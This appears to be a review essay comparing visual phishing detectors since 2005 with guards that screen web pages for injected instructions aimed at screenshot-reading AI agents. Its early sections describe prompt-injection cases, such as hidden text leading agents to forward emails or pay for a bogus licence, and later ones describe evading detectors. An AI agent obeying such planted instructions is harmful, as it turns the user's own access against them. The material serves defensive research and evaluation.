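# Visual phishing detection since 2005 and its lessons for guards that protect vision-based web agents

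## Phishing pages, web agents and the two detection problems

In phishing, an attacker builds a webpage that imitates the page of a company the victims trust, then collects the passwords or card numbers they type into it. Since about 2005, researchers have tried to catch these pages with visual phishing detectors, which judge a page by how it looks in a browser, usually by comparing it with known brands. Web agents, AI systems that read webpages and act on them for a user, face a newer but similar problem. Many of them read pages through screenshots, and attackers plant text or images in pages to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. To prevent this, developers have built guards, which are separate models or programs that screen a page for these injected instructions before the agent acts on it.

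Researchers have published methods, evasions and measured failures in visual phishing detection for about twenty years, but have studied guards for agents that read screenshots for only a few years. Which lessons from phishing detection apply to these guards, and where does the comparison fail?

### Why address checks were not enough

Divakaran and Oest (2022), in *Phishing Detection Leveraging Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, describe the usual phishing attack. The attacker puts a copy of a login page, such as Amazon's, on another domain and sends the link to many people by email or social network. A visitor who mistakes the copy for the original types in a username and password, which the attacker uses to log in to the real site. Few people would give a Facebook password to a page that did not look like Facebook, so the copy includes the logo, input form and login button that the victim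 expects.

Browsers check each address against a blocklist, a list of known phishing addresses. Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft SmartScreen together cover nearly 95% of internet users, according to *PhishLang* (2024). A lookup is fast and can run on the user's own computer. But a page is added to the list only after a crawler has visited it and classified it as harmful, and attackers open new addresses rapidly. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counted 1,450,117 reported attacks from May to July 2026, on 1,129,248 domain names. Those attacks imitated only 1,598 brands, an average of about 700 domains per brand.

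*ReDence* (2026), which presents a system for finding scam sites, gives a recent measure of the lag. Google Safe Browsing covered 44.1% of the password-stealing sites that the system found, and Norton Safe Web covered 49.9%. The researchers then reported their full set of 4,042 sites, including other kinds of scam, and Safe Browsing's coverage of that set rose from 16.3% to 33.0% over seven days. All of these sites were found by one system, so the percentages may not hold for phishing in general.

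A program can also judge the address by its length, odd characters or words. The best such model that Divakaran and Oest discuss detected about 76% of phishing addresses while wrongly flagging one harmless address in a thousand. This method is weak because the attacker chooses nearly everything in the address, and a shortened link leaves very little to judge. The page's code offers more evidence, such as forms that ask for a password, but the attacker also writes the code and can use scripts that assemble the page only in the victim's browser.

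A page's appearance seemed harder for attackers to disguise, because the victim has to recognise the brand. Most visual phishing detectors therefore keep a reference list of screenshots or logos of protected brands, together with the brands' legitimate domains. If a page resembles a listed brand, the detector makes a brand-domain check, which tests whether the page is on one of that brand's domains. Divakaran and Oest cite work in which the hundred most imitated brands accounted for around 95% of attacks, so the list can be short. However, fully loading and capturing a page takes around two seconds, which is long for a check that has to finish before the user sees anything.

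### From a page to an action

A website sends the browser HTML, which is text marked up with tags. The browser turns it into a DOM (Document Object Model) tree, a nested structure in which a form, for example, contains a text box and a button. It then applies the style rules, works out where everything goes and paints the result as pixels, which a screenshot copies. The browser also derives an accessibility tree, originally meant for screen readers and similar aids, which *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes as the subset of the DOM tree that matters for presenting the content. One entry in an example from *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), "[14]: button 'Reload Data'", gives a number, a role and a label, but no colour or position.

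A page view is a form in which a web page can reach a model. Common views are HTML, the accessibility tree, the screenshot and Markdown, a light text notation that keeps headings and links and drops most of the rest. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sort agents by the view they mainly rely on. OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Claude and Gemini work from screenshots, Browser Use parses HTML, and the WebSurfer agent in Microsoft's AutoGen uses the accessibility tree. An agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button that an agent working from HTML may have at once, along with text that no human visitor sees. Some systems combine views, as in the experiments in *ANGLER* (2026), which supply both the accessibility tree and a screenshot.

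Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, write one step of an agent's work as

aₜ = f(oₜ, pᵤ, pₛ, Hₜ)

Here f is a language model that accepts images as well as text. The observation oₜ consists of one or more page views at step t, pᵤ is the user's request, pₛ is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and Hₜ is the list of earlier actions, which some agents leave out. The output aₜ is an action with its details filled in. In *ANGLER* the model identifies an element by its number, as in "click [14]". A model given only screenshots usually has to output mouse and keyboard operations instead. In the loop that OpenAI's *Computer use* describes, the developer's program runs the actions that the model returns, captures the new screen and sends it back, until the model returns no more actions.

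### Injected instructions on live sites

An attacker who can alter the page can alter oₜ, and a successful attack changes aₜ to an action the attacker chose. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page as one input, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and content to read. The attacker may own the site, have broken into it, or be an ordinary user who posts a comment or product picture. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a user who asks the agent to draft replies to some emails, where a hidden instruction in one email could lead the agent to forward the others to the attacker.

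Such instructions are already on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known phrasings, added results from two indexes of internet-facing servers, and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. The largest group, 8,894, is meant to disrupt whatever system reads the page, mostly by making it produce garbage. There are 4,093 meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse, 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors, and only 13 meant to extract data.

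The study shows that people plant instructions for AI systems on live sites, but it provides much weaker evidence about how often they do so in a form that a screenshot would capture. About 70% of the instructions sit in parts of the response that a browser never draws, and only 236 of the 15,387 were visible on the page, so a screenshot would miss nearly all of them. The search also relied on matching text, so it would have missed instructions drawn into images.

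Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received HTML. These rates come from summarising, which is a milder test than acting. Larger models mostly did better than small ones.

Other findings suggest more serious intent. Google scanned several versions of one of the same web archives and saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it found little sophistication in them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. In one, a fake software manual carried hidden text that directed coding agents to pay for a bogus licence key, and 4 of the 26 models that Zscaler tried made the payment. In the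 other, attackers imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank on a lookalike domain, with hidden text that presented the copy as the authoritative site. Two models rated the copy legitimate, but none did once Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. The second campaign is phishing aimed at an agent, and the comparison that helped the models is roughly what a reference list provides.

### The two problems side by side

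Guards differ in what they read and in what happens when they flag something. Some, such as *SnapGuard* (2026), work from screenshots alone. In *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the guard receives the same page as the agent and works in parallel with it. If the guard rejects the agent's proposed action, the task ends unless the user approves the action by hand. Anthropic uses a softer response in its browser product. When a detector flags content, the model receives a warning to treat it with suspicion and, if needed, to check with the user.

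| | Visual phishing detector | Guard for a web agent |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A screenshot, the page's address and a reference list | One or more page views, sometimes with the user's request |
| What it decides | Whether the page looks like a protected brand but sits on another domain | Whether the page contains an instruction meant to divert the agent |
| Who the victim is | The person who types in a password | The agent's user, through the agent |
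| What a miss costs | Stolen credentials, money or identity | Whatever the agent has the power to do, such as leaking data or downloading malware |
| What a false alarm costs | A warning or block on a legitimate site | A stopped task or a needless request for approval |

The two decisions differ more than they appear to in the table. Once a phishing detector has correctly recognised a brand, it can check whether the domain belongs to that brand, a fact that doesn't depend on the page's content. A guard has no equally simple check. Ordinary pages are full of instructions to click, sign in or confirm, and the guard has to work out which of them serve somebody other than the user. The potential harm from a missed attack is also less limited. A phishing page gets what the victim types into it, whereas an agent in the user's own browser may have access to the user's accounts on many sites.

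### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector typically gives each page a score and flags the page if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The results fall into four counts: malicious pages flagged, malicious pages missed, harmless pages flagged and harmless pages passed. The detection rate is the share of malicious pages that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless pages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are malicious. F1 combines precision (P) and detection rate (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

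Chen and colleagues tested several models as guards on 500 malicious and 500 harmless pages. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, and Prompt-Guard-1, a small classifier built to detect injected instructions.

| | GPT-4.1 | Prompt-Guard-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious pages flagged | 249 | 467 |
| Malicious pages missed | 251 | 33 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 0 | 405 |
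| Harmless pages passed | 500 | 95 |
| Detection rate | 49.8% | 93.4% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 81.0% |
| Precision | 100% | 53.6% |
| F1 | 66.5% | 68.1% |

GPT-4.1 and Prompt-Guard-1 have nearly equal F1 scores, with Prompt-Guard-1 slightly ahead, but they would behave very differently in use. GPT-4.1 missed half the attacks, while Prompt-Guard-1 flagged four in five harmless pages, which no user would tolerate for long. An F1 score reported without a false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that a guard is usable.

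Lowering a detector's threshold catches more phishing pages but also flags more harmless ones. At a threshold of zero, the detector flags every page, so its detection rate is 100%. Divakaran and Oest therefore recommend reporting the detection rate at several fixed false alarm rates. They consider one false alarm in ten harmless pages clearly unacceptable for browsing and want tests at one in a thousand or lower.

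Even that may be too many when attacks are rare. In the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about 8 pages in a million held a confirmed injected instruction. Over a million of those pages, a guard that caught every injection and had a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would raise 8 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, a precision below 1%. Precision in actual use could be a good deal higher, because agents do not visit pages at random and a search for known phrasings undercounts injections. But a test set that is half malicious, like the one in the table, does not measure it.

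### What the attacker knows and can change

A white-box attacker knows the target's inner workings. For web agents, Liu and colleagues take these to be the model's parameters, the system prompt and which page views the agent uses. A black-box attacker knows none of these. The same terms apply to attackers trying to get past a detector or guard. Five of the six published attacks on web agents that Liu and colleagues catalogue have a black-box form, so keeping the model secret is not much of a defence by itself.

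Inside knowledge matters most for pixel-level perturbations, which are small computed changes to an image that people hardly notice but that alter a model's output. An attacker normally calculates them using the target model, or using a substitute in the hope that they will also work on the target. Visible changes, such as removing or recolouring a logo, don't require this calculation. Cloaking doesn't either, but the attacker needs some way to tell the detector from the victim in order to show them different pages. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the detector or agent responds, which is possible even in a black-box setting if the attacker can try enough times.

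## Comparing whole pages: layout, colour and learned similarity

The earliest visual phishing detectors compared a whole suspect page with a genuine one and flagged it if the two were too alike. Some matched the pages' code piece by piece, and others measured distances between screenshots. Each method relies on an assumption about how attackers build their pages, and much of the progress from 2005 to 2019 came from replacing one assumption with another.

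### Matching blocks and page code

*Detection of Phishing Webpages based on Visual Similarity* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2005) described a tool that helps companies find copies of their own pages. The program gathers suspicious addresses from emails, or generates them by varying the company's own address, and compares the page at each one with the genuine page. It divides both pages into blocks of text and images. For a text block it records features such as colour, border and alignment, and for an image block it records the dominant colour, size and alternative text. A weighted sum of these features gives the similarity of two blocks, and a matching algorithm finds the best overall pairing.

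The program then calculates three scores. Block similarity is the weighted average similarity of the matched pairs. Layout similarity is the weighted number of matched blocks divided by the number of blocks in the genuine page, counting only pairs in which both blocks fit the arrangement of the other matches. Style similarity compares how often each font, background colour, alignment and line spacing occurs on the two pages. The program reports the page if any score exceeds its threshold.

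The test used 8 phishing pages, which imitated 6 genuine ones, and the homepages of 320 banks. With a threshold of 0.9, the program missed one phishing page and raised no false alarms. With 0.7, it missed none and raised four false alarms. These results are evidence that the idea can work, but with only eight phishing pages, each miss changes the detection rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the sample is too small to estimate how often it would work.

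The layout score is based on the assumption that an attacker copies the genuine page's source code and edits it slightly, since writing an imitation from scratch takes more effort. The tool also protects only pages specified in advance.

Rosiello, Kirda and colleagues (2007) removed the need for a prepared list in *A Layout-Similarity-Based Approach for Detecting Phishing Pages*. When a user logs in to a new site, their browser extension, DOMAntiPhish, stores the page's DOM tree and a hash of the password (a scrambled form that is hard to reverse). If the user later types the same password on another domain, the extension compares the two pages' trees and raises an alarm only if they are similar. An earlier version raised an alarm at every such reuse, which was a nuisance for anyone who used one password on many sites.

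To compare two trees, the extension looks for subtrees that occur in both, takes the largest match with the fewest differences, removes it and repeats until nothing more matches. The similarity is

Γ = (1/|V|) Σ W(v)

where V is the set of tags in the genuine page and the sum runs over all of them. W(v) is 1 for a tag with a perfect counterpart and 0 for a tag with none. Imperfect matches lose 0.3 if the tags differ in type or if one lacks children that the other has, 0.1 if their attributes differ, and 0.05 if the attributes have different values. Suppose the genuine page has ten tags, of which seven match perfectly, one matches with a penalty of 0.3 and two have no counterpart. Then Γ = (7 + 0.7)/10 = 0.77, and the extension raises an alarm at any threshold below that.

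Rosiello and colleagues tested thresholds on just over two hundred websites. At 0.5, the extension caught every phishing page but wrongly flagged 16.9% of the harmless ones. At 0.7, it had no false alarms but missed 18.4% of the phishing pages. The researchers still preferred 0.5, because a higher threshold would let an attacker evade detection with smaller changes to the code. A simpler version, which counted matching tags and ignored the tree structure, had a false alarm rate of 30.3% at 0.5.

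A false alarm rate of 16.9% would be far too high for a detector that examined every page. It matters less here because the extension compares pages only when somebody reuses a password. This trigger also limits what the extension can catch. Jain and Gupta (2017) point out in *Phishing Detection* that it compares a new page only with pages the user has already visited. A fake page that asks for something the user has never entered before would not trigger a comparison.

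The more serious weakness is that two pages can look the same and have very different DOM trees. Rosiello and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could build a copy from images or rewrite its code. Jain and Gupta list images, Flash, ActiveX and Java applets among what attackers substitute for HTML text. Lowering the threshold helps only a little against a page whose DOM tree consists of a single image.

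### From code to pixels

Kirda and Kruegel, who had both worked on DOMAntiPhish, tried to fix this a year later. In the method of Medvet, Kirda and Kruegel (2008), in *Visual-Similarity-Based Phishing Detection*, the program no longer compares the structure of the code. It extracts three kinds of evidence:

- each visible piece of text, with its colours, font, size and position
- each visible image, with its source address, area, colours, position and a low-resolution summary of its content
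- the whole visible part of the page as a single picture

The program compares every text element on one page with every text element on the other, and does the same for images. It then averages only the ten best text matches and the five best image matches, without using any element twice. An average over all the pairs would be easy to dilute. A phishing page might reproduce a logo and two buttons perfectly and also contain dozens of small graphics that the victim never notices, and those would drag the score down. The final score is

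s = aₜsₜ + aᵢsᵢ + aₒsₒ

where sₜ, sᵢ and sₒ are the similarities for text, images and overall appearance, and the coefficients set their relative importance. If s reaches a threshold, the program treats the pages as similar. Medvet and colleagues fitted the coefficients and the threshold on 14 phishing pairs (a phishing page and its target) and 21 harmless pairs.

On a separate set of 27 phishing pairs and 140 harmless pairs, the program missed two attacks and raised no false alarms. A hundred of the harmless pairs included a login form, which makes the test fairer than comparing login pages with news articles. Both misses came from the seven phishing pages that differed noticeably from their targets, and a careful visitor might have rejected those too. However, zero false alarms in 140 pairs is compatible with a true rate of around 2%. Comparing two unrelated pages initially took about 11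 seconds. The researchers reduced this to a few milliseconds by having the program check overall appearance first and stop once the threshold was out of reach.

This method tolerates a rewritten DOM tree, but two of its three scores still use text and image addresses from the code. By 2006, Fu, Liu and Deng had already compared pages without using the code, in *EMD based Visual Similarity for Detection of Phishing Webpages*. Liu and Deng had also worked on the block method, and Fu (2006) explains in *Web Identity Security* that the approach changed because comparing HTML does not reflect how the human eye judges two pages.

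Their program shrinks each screenshot to 100 by 100 pixels and reduces every colour channel to 8 levels. For each remaining colour it records the number of pixels and their average position, called the centroid, and it keeps the 20 most common colours. It compares two such summaries using the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). One page's colours are treated as heaps of earth and the other's as holes to fill, and the distance is the average cost of moving a unit of earth in the cheapest possible way:

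EMD = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼdᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ

fᵢⱼ is the amount that moves from colour i on one page to colour j on the other. No heap can supply more than it holds, no hole can take more than its size, and as much as possible has to move. The distance dᵢⱼ is a weighted average of how much the two colours differ and how far apart their centroids are, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The similarity of the pages is (1 − EMD)^0.5, so identical pages score 1.

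In this example, a blue banner covers the top 20% of a genuine page and the other 80% is white. In a copy of the page, the banner covers the top 30% and the other 70% is white. White and blue differ completely in two of the four colour channels (the fourth is transparency), so the distance between them is √2/√4 ≈ 0.707. If colour and position count equally, the costs are as follows.

| From genuine page to copy | Colour difference | Centroid distance | Cost | Share moved |
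|---|---|---|---|---|
| White to white | 0 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 70% |
| White to blue | 0.707 | 0.318 | 0.513 | 10% |
| Blue to blue | 0 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 20% |
| Blue to white | 0.707 | 0.389 | 0.548 | 0% |

Most of the earth stays within its own colour and adds almost nothing to the distance. The total distance is about 0.067, most of it from the tenth of the page that has to change from white to blue. The similarity is therefore √0.933 ≈ 0.966.

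An unrelated company's page might have a banner the same size as the genuine one, but red. The white areas match exactly, and the blue and red fifths are 0.354 apart, so the distance between the pages is 0.071 and the similarity is 0.964, almost the same as for the copy. Real pages are easier to tell apart, because twenty colours carry far more information than two, but a single threshold still would not suit every page. Fu and colleagues gave each protected page its own threshold, chosen to produce the fewest errors on 1,000 random pages and 11 phishing pages. On a scale of 0 to 100, the thresholds ranged from about 74 to 96.

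They tested the method on 10,268 homepages and the 11 phishing pages, which imitated 8 protected pages. It found 9 of the 11 and raised 5 false alarms, roughly one for every 2,000 homepages. When they also flagged the next three pages below each threshold, it found 10 and raised 27 false alarms. The reported "classification precision" of 99.95% is essentially the share of all pages that the method classified correctly. Precision as usually defined was 64% (9 of the 14 flagged pages), and it fell to 27% with the extra pages.

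The large harmless set was an improvement on earlier tests. The detection rate is much less informative, because the same 11 phishing pages were also used to help set the thresholds. One of the misses, a fake page for the bank ICBC (Asia), looked nothing like the original. The method still assumes that a phishing page, however it is built, will resemble the particular screenshot on file.

Even when a fake page resembles its target, a formula applied to pixels may not detect the resemblance. In *How Phishing Pages Look Like?*, Bartoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2018) collected 805 phishing pages and compared them with their targets using a measure based on file compression. If two images have much in common, compressing them together produces a file little larger than compressing one alone. Phishing pages tended to be closer to their own targets than to other companies' pages. However, some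 pairs that looked very similar to a person scored as dissimilar, and a detector using this measure would have missed them. The Earth Mover's Distance is a different formula, so this is only indirect evidence about it.

Their difficulty collecting screenshots also helps to explain why the early test sets were so small. About 70% of the screenshots they could get from PhishTank, a public list of reported phishing pages, were unusable, often because a browser or hosting company had already blocked the page. About 80% of the entries that named a target imitated either Facebook or PayPal.

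### Comparing a page with its own site

All of these methods need a genuine page to compare with, so they miss attacks that imitate a company that nobody has listed or that the user has never visited. *DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by comparing a page with the homepage of the site that hosts it, and flags the page if the two differ too much. Many attackers break into a legitimate website and add a phishing page to it, which spares them from registering a domain and lets them benefit from the site's good reputation. Of the 87,901 domains linked to phishing in a 2014 industry survey that the paper cites, 59,485 belonged to legitimate sites that had been broken into. The attacker usually leaves the other pages intact to avoid alerting the owner, so a fake bank login on a bakery's website will look unlike the bakery's own pages.

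The program calculates 11 features from the HTML of the two pages, and a linear classifier combines them into one score. Most of the features use the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across the two sets. If two pages contain five distinct links between them and have one in common, the index for links is 0.2. Other features compare style sheets, image addresses, copyright notices and titles, and two yes-or-no features record whether the page links to the homepage and whether it uses the same language.

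The second part divides each page's screenshot into 21 overlapping tiles: the full image, its quarters and its sixteenths. For every tile, it counts the colours and edge directions, takes the smaller of the two pages' counts for each colour or direction, and passes the results to another linear classifier. In the simplest version, the final score is the higher of the two classifiers' scores, so an attacker has to evade both.

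Corona and colleagues collected 1,012 phishing pages and 4,499 legitimate pages from the same compromised sites. They trained their detector, DeltaPhish, on 60% of the sites, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. It detected more than 99% of the phishing pages with a false alarm rate below 1%. The HTML classifier contributed most to this result. Alone, it detected over 97% of the phishing pages with a false alarm rate under 0.5%, whereas the screenshot classifier detected a little over 80% with a false alarm rate of 1%.

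This makes the system's dependence on HTML a concern. In a simulated attack by someone who knew the classifier's weights, altering a single feature defeated the HTML classifier. Versions of the combined system designed to resist such attacks still detected more than 70% of phishing pages, because they relied more on the screenshots. The researchers did not simulate an attack on the screenshots, reasoning that changing the page's appearance would make the fraud easier for victims to recognise.

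Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz, whose own detector comes next, found many duplicate phishing screenshots in the dataset. The phishing pages were mostly sparse login forms, while the legitimate pages had more content. A classifier could score well on this data partly by recognising login forms, and it might then fail on a legitimate site's login page.

DeltaPhish needs no list of brands, but it is designed for phishing pages that attackers place on other people's websites. If the attacker puts a fake login page on a newly registered domain, there may be no contrasting homepage to compare it with. DeltaPhish also relies on a site's legitimate pages resembling its homepage, which they do not always do. Corona and colleagues imagined it running in a firewall that protects a particular website, and it seems better suited to that than to a browser.

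### Learning what a site looks like

Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz (2019), in *VisualPhishNet*, returned to the reference list but dropped the assumption that a phishing page copies a listed page. Most earlier lists covered a few dozen pages at most. An attacker could imitate another page of the same site, or use a new background picture, and the match might fail. The researchers wanted a detector that recognises any page in a company's style, including pages the company never published.

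Their list contains 9,363 screenshots from 155 websites. They took the sites from phishing reports and, for each one, captured the pages linked from its homepage. A neural network converts every screenshot into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers, and training adjusts the network so that pages from the same site end up close together. Each training example is a triplet of screenshots: an anchor a, a positive p from the same site and a negative n from a different site. The network minimises the triplet loss

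L = Σ max(‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α, 0)

where f(x) is the embedding of screenshot x and the sum runs over the triplets. The margin α, which the researchers set to 2.2, is how much farther away the negative has to be than the positive, in squared distance. If the squared distances are 1 to the positive and 5 to the negative, the expression is 1 − 5 + 2.2 = −1.8, so the loss is 0 and the network learns nothing from the example. If the negative is at 2, the loss is 1.2, and training pushes it away. Random triplets soon become too easy, so a second stage of training concentrates on hard ones: screenshots of the same site that the network still places far apart, and screenshots of different sites that it places close together.

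VisualPhishNet runs the brand-domain check first and passes any page on a listed site's own domain. For every other page, it finds the stored screenshot with the closest embedding and flags the page if the distance is below a threshold, which the researchers set at about 8. The matched screenshot also indicates which brand the page imitates.

If every phishing page in the test were a copy of a listed page, a program that only found near-duplicates would do well, and the test would not measure whether the network had learned a site's general style. The researchers therefore did not look for the original of each phishing page, and many have no counterpart on the list. To confirm this, they measured the distances between pages with a standard image network and found that the phishing pages were about as far from their targets' listed pages as harmless pages from other sites were from the list.

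However, the network was trained on some phishing pages as well as the genuine screenshots. The researchers removed duplicates from 10,250 captured phishing pages, leaving 1,195, then used 40% of these for training and the other 60% for testing. When they trained on only 20%, the share of test pages matched to the right brand fell from 81% to 74%.

At the chosen threshold, the system detected about 93% of phishing pages with a false alarm rate of about 4%, measured on harmless pages from a set of 683 that deliberately included many forms. The area under its ROC curve was 0.9879, which is the probability that a random phishing page scores as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Divakaran and Oest want detectors tested at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, far below 4%. For false alarm rates between 0 and 1%, the reported curve implies an average detection rate of about 87%. This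 drops to about 79% with a larger harmless set, drawn from the 10,000 most popular websites.

On the same data, the standard image network without further training matched 51% of phishing pages to the right brand. An older technique based on edge directions matched 28%, and one based on distinctive points in the image matched under 7%. Learning clearly helped, but many of the test pages had no counterpart, so the test was bound to be hard for techniques designed to find one. The comparison also left out the Earth Mover's Distance and the method of Medvet and colleagues.

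Results depended heavily on which phishing pages were in the test. The system identified the right brand for 93% of 955 pages that appeared after training, but for only 81% of the original set. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the lower figure to crude and unusual imitations that earlier researchers had often excluded. Missing such pages may do little harm, because participants in an online study said they would trust only 3% of the dissimilar pages, compared with 65% of those that looked more like their targets. The false alarms are a bigger concern, because they tended to be ordinary login forms whose colours and layout resembled a form on the list.

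The network seems to use more than the logo. It correctly matched a phishing page that showed no logo. Of 125 harmless pages that displayed a listed site's logo, such as news articles or pages with a "sign in with" button, it matched only about 3% to that site. This is useful because a detector that reacted to every Facebook button would raise too many false alarms.

Abdelnabi and colleagues assume an attacker who may imitate all or part of any page on a listed site, and may add faint noise, but who avoids large changes to logos and colour themes, which might alert the victim. They also assume that the attacker picks a listed brand. This is reasonable for most attacks, because lists of popular websites, including the leading sites in categories such as banking, covered about 88% of the phishing pages the researchers had collected. Longer lists make matching somewhat harder, and adding 32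 or 38 sites lowered the share of correct matches from 81% to about 78%.

According to *Tear Off Your Disguise*, a database of protected sites is also hard to keep complete and current, partly because legitimate sites change their layouts. VisualPhishNet tolerated small changes to a logo's font or colours, but a major redesign might require new screenshots and retraining. Some of its errors came from phishing pages that imitated an old Microsoft login form after Microsoft had replaced it.

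## Recognising logos and checking the domain

Companies tend to change their logos less often than their login pages, and victims need to see some sign of the brand before they type in their password. From about 2011, some researchers therefore compared only the logos. This made detectors less sensitive to layout, but they had to find and recognise a small picture on a large page.

### Matching points in an image

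*PhishZoo* (Afroz and Greenstadt, 2011) proposed storing a profile of how each trusted site looks and comparing new pages with the profiles. It reported 96% accuracy, similar to that of blocklists. Unlike a blocklist, it could also catch attacks that nobody had reported yet, including those on small targets such as a company's intranet.

PhishZoo detects logos using SIFT (Scale-Invariant Feature Transform). SIFT picks out distinctive points in an image, such as corners, and describes the area around each one in numbers that change little if the image is resized or rotated. PhishZoo applies SIFT to the stored logo and the screenshot, then calculates the fraction of the logo's points that match points in the screenshot. If 25 of a logo's 50 points match, the score is 0.5. If the score is above a chosen threshold, PhishZoo classifies the logo as present on the page.

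Ten years later, in *Phishpedia*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this method on 29,496 phishing pages and 29,951 harmless ones. They wrote their own version because the original code was not public. It detected 81.8% of the phishing pages, but its precision was only 68.9% and it took about 18 seconds per page. It named the right brand for only 28.5% of the phishing pages it caught, so most of its detections were accidental. A phishing page is on none of the listed brands' domains, so matching it to the wrong brand still raises the alarm.

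SIFT often matched a logo's points to unrelated parts of the page. In one example, a phishing page that carried the logo of the bank ABSA scored 0.27, while a harmless page scored 0.48 for the same logo, so no threshold could have classified both correctly.

Whole-page comparison did no better in the same test. With one stored screenshot for each of 181 brands, the Earth Mover's Distance detected 76.2% of phishing pages with a precision of 52.0%. Its precision rose to 89.0% with about 3,000 stored screenshots of earlier phishing pages, but checking each page then took 15.6 seconds. Logos were reasonable to compare, but SIFT did not recognise them well enough.

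### One PayPal page, step by step

Phishpedia, built by Lin and colleagues, replaces SIFT with two neural networks. Suppose an attacker puts an imitation of PayPal's login page on the domain paypal-verify.example. Phishpedia opens the page in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the page can do no harm, and takes a screenshot. Taking the screenshot lasts about ten times as long as all the analysis that follows.

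The first network finds the logo. It converts the screenshot into a coarse grid of visual features and proposes rectangles that probably contain an object. It then classifies each rectangle as a logo or an input box and adjusts its edges. On this page it might find PayPal's logo at the top and a Facebook icon at the bottom. Phishpedia keeps only the logo with the highest confidence score and treats it as the page's identity. To train the network, Lin and colleagues had people mark the identifying logo on screenshots of popular websites, so it can learn to score that logo above others on the page.

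The second network converts the cropped logo into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The researchers trained it to name the brand in pictures of logos from 2,341 brands, then trained it further on the 181 brands in their reference list. Finally, they removed the layers that produce the name and kept the numbers that had fed into them. They also tried the triplet loss, the training method behind VisualPhishNet. With it, Phishpedia detected 78.6% of phishing pages with a precision of 88.6%, compared with 88.7% and 99.1% in the same experiment without it. The triplet loss did worse because one brand's logos can look very different from each other, and forcing their vectors together also made the vectors of different brands similar.

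Phishpedia compares the logo's vector u with the vector v of every stored logo, using the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. If the vectors had three numbers instead of 2,048, the logo on the suspect page might be (3, 4, 0), a stored PayPal logo (4, 3, 0) and another company's logo (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5. The similarity to PayPal is (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96, and the similarity to the other company is (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48. Lin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.83, so Phishpedia would match the page to PayPal.

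The last step is the brand-domain check. The reference list gives PayPal's legitimate domains, and paypal-verify.example is not among them, so Phishpedia reports the page as phishing and names PayPal as the target. Phishpedia would have passed the same page on paypal.com.

Checking the domain against the brand in the logo is the most dependable part of the design. An attacker can change everything on the page but normally cannot put it on PayPal's domain, and a similar-looking address doesn't help. The check needs a complete list of each brand's domains, because a missing entry can cause a false alarm on a genuine page. It also cannot determine why a logo is on a page, and companies often display each other's logos.

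At the chosen threshold, Phishpedia detected 87.1% of the phishing pages with a precision of 98.2%, and it named the right brand for 99.2% of those it caught. These figures imply about 470 false alarms, or roughly 1.6% of the harmless pages. This rate is far lower than that of the older methods, but still well above the recommended one in a thousand.

The test probably overstates how well the system works. Lin and colleagues chose the 181 brands because they accounted for 99.1% of the phishing pages in their own collection, so almost no attack in the test imitated an unlisted brand. They had also trained the logo finder on most of the harmless pages in the test. However, they trained neither network on phishing pages, so the system could not have memorised the attacks.

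Phishpedia can also protect a new brand without retraining. When the researchers limited the final stage of training to 130 brands, the system still recognised 87.5% of the phishing pages that imitated the other 51.

### Does the page ask for a password?

A news site may show an Instagram icon, and a shop may offer a "sign in with Google" button. If Phishpedia mistakes one of these for the site's own logo, it will raise a false alarm because the domain does not match. In *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe PhishIntention, which they built to reduce such errors by also checking whether the page tries to collect credentials. Liu and Lin also led the work on Phishpedia and later built the two systems described below, so most of these comparisons come from the systems' designers.

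PhishIntention first locates five kinds of element on the screenshot: logos, input boxes, buttons, text labels and larger blocks. It then compares the logo with 3,061 stored logos from 277 brands. Phishpedia's network was less reliable on logos that consist mainly of text, and once matched the logo of a company called NSK to Visa's. PhishIntention therefore adds a second set of numbers to the logo's vector, taken from a network trained to read text in images. These numbers capture the shapes of the letters without the system having to read out the words, which would take about half a second per logo. This raised the share of logos matched correctly from 83.5% to 89.1%.

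If the logo matches a brand but the domain does not, PhishIntention uses a classifier to check whether the page has a form that asks for credentials. Finding an input box is not enough, because it might be a search box. The classifier takes the screenshot and five maps, each showing where one kind of element appears on the page. It classified 95.0% of test pages correctly, compared with 60.8% for a rule based on input boxes alone.

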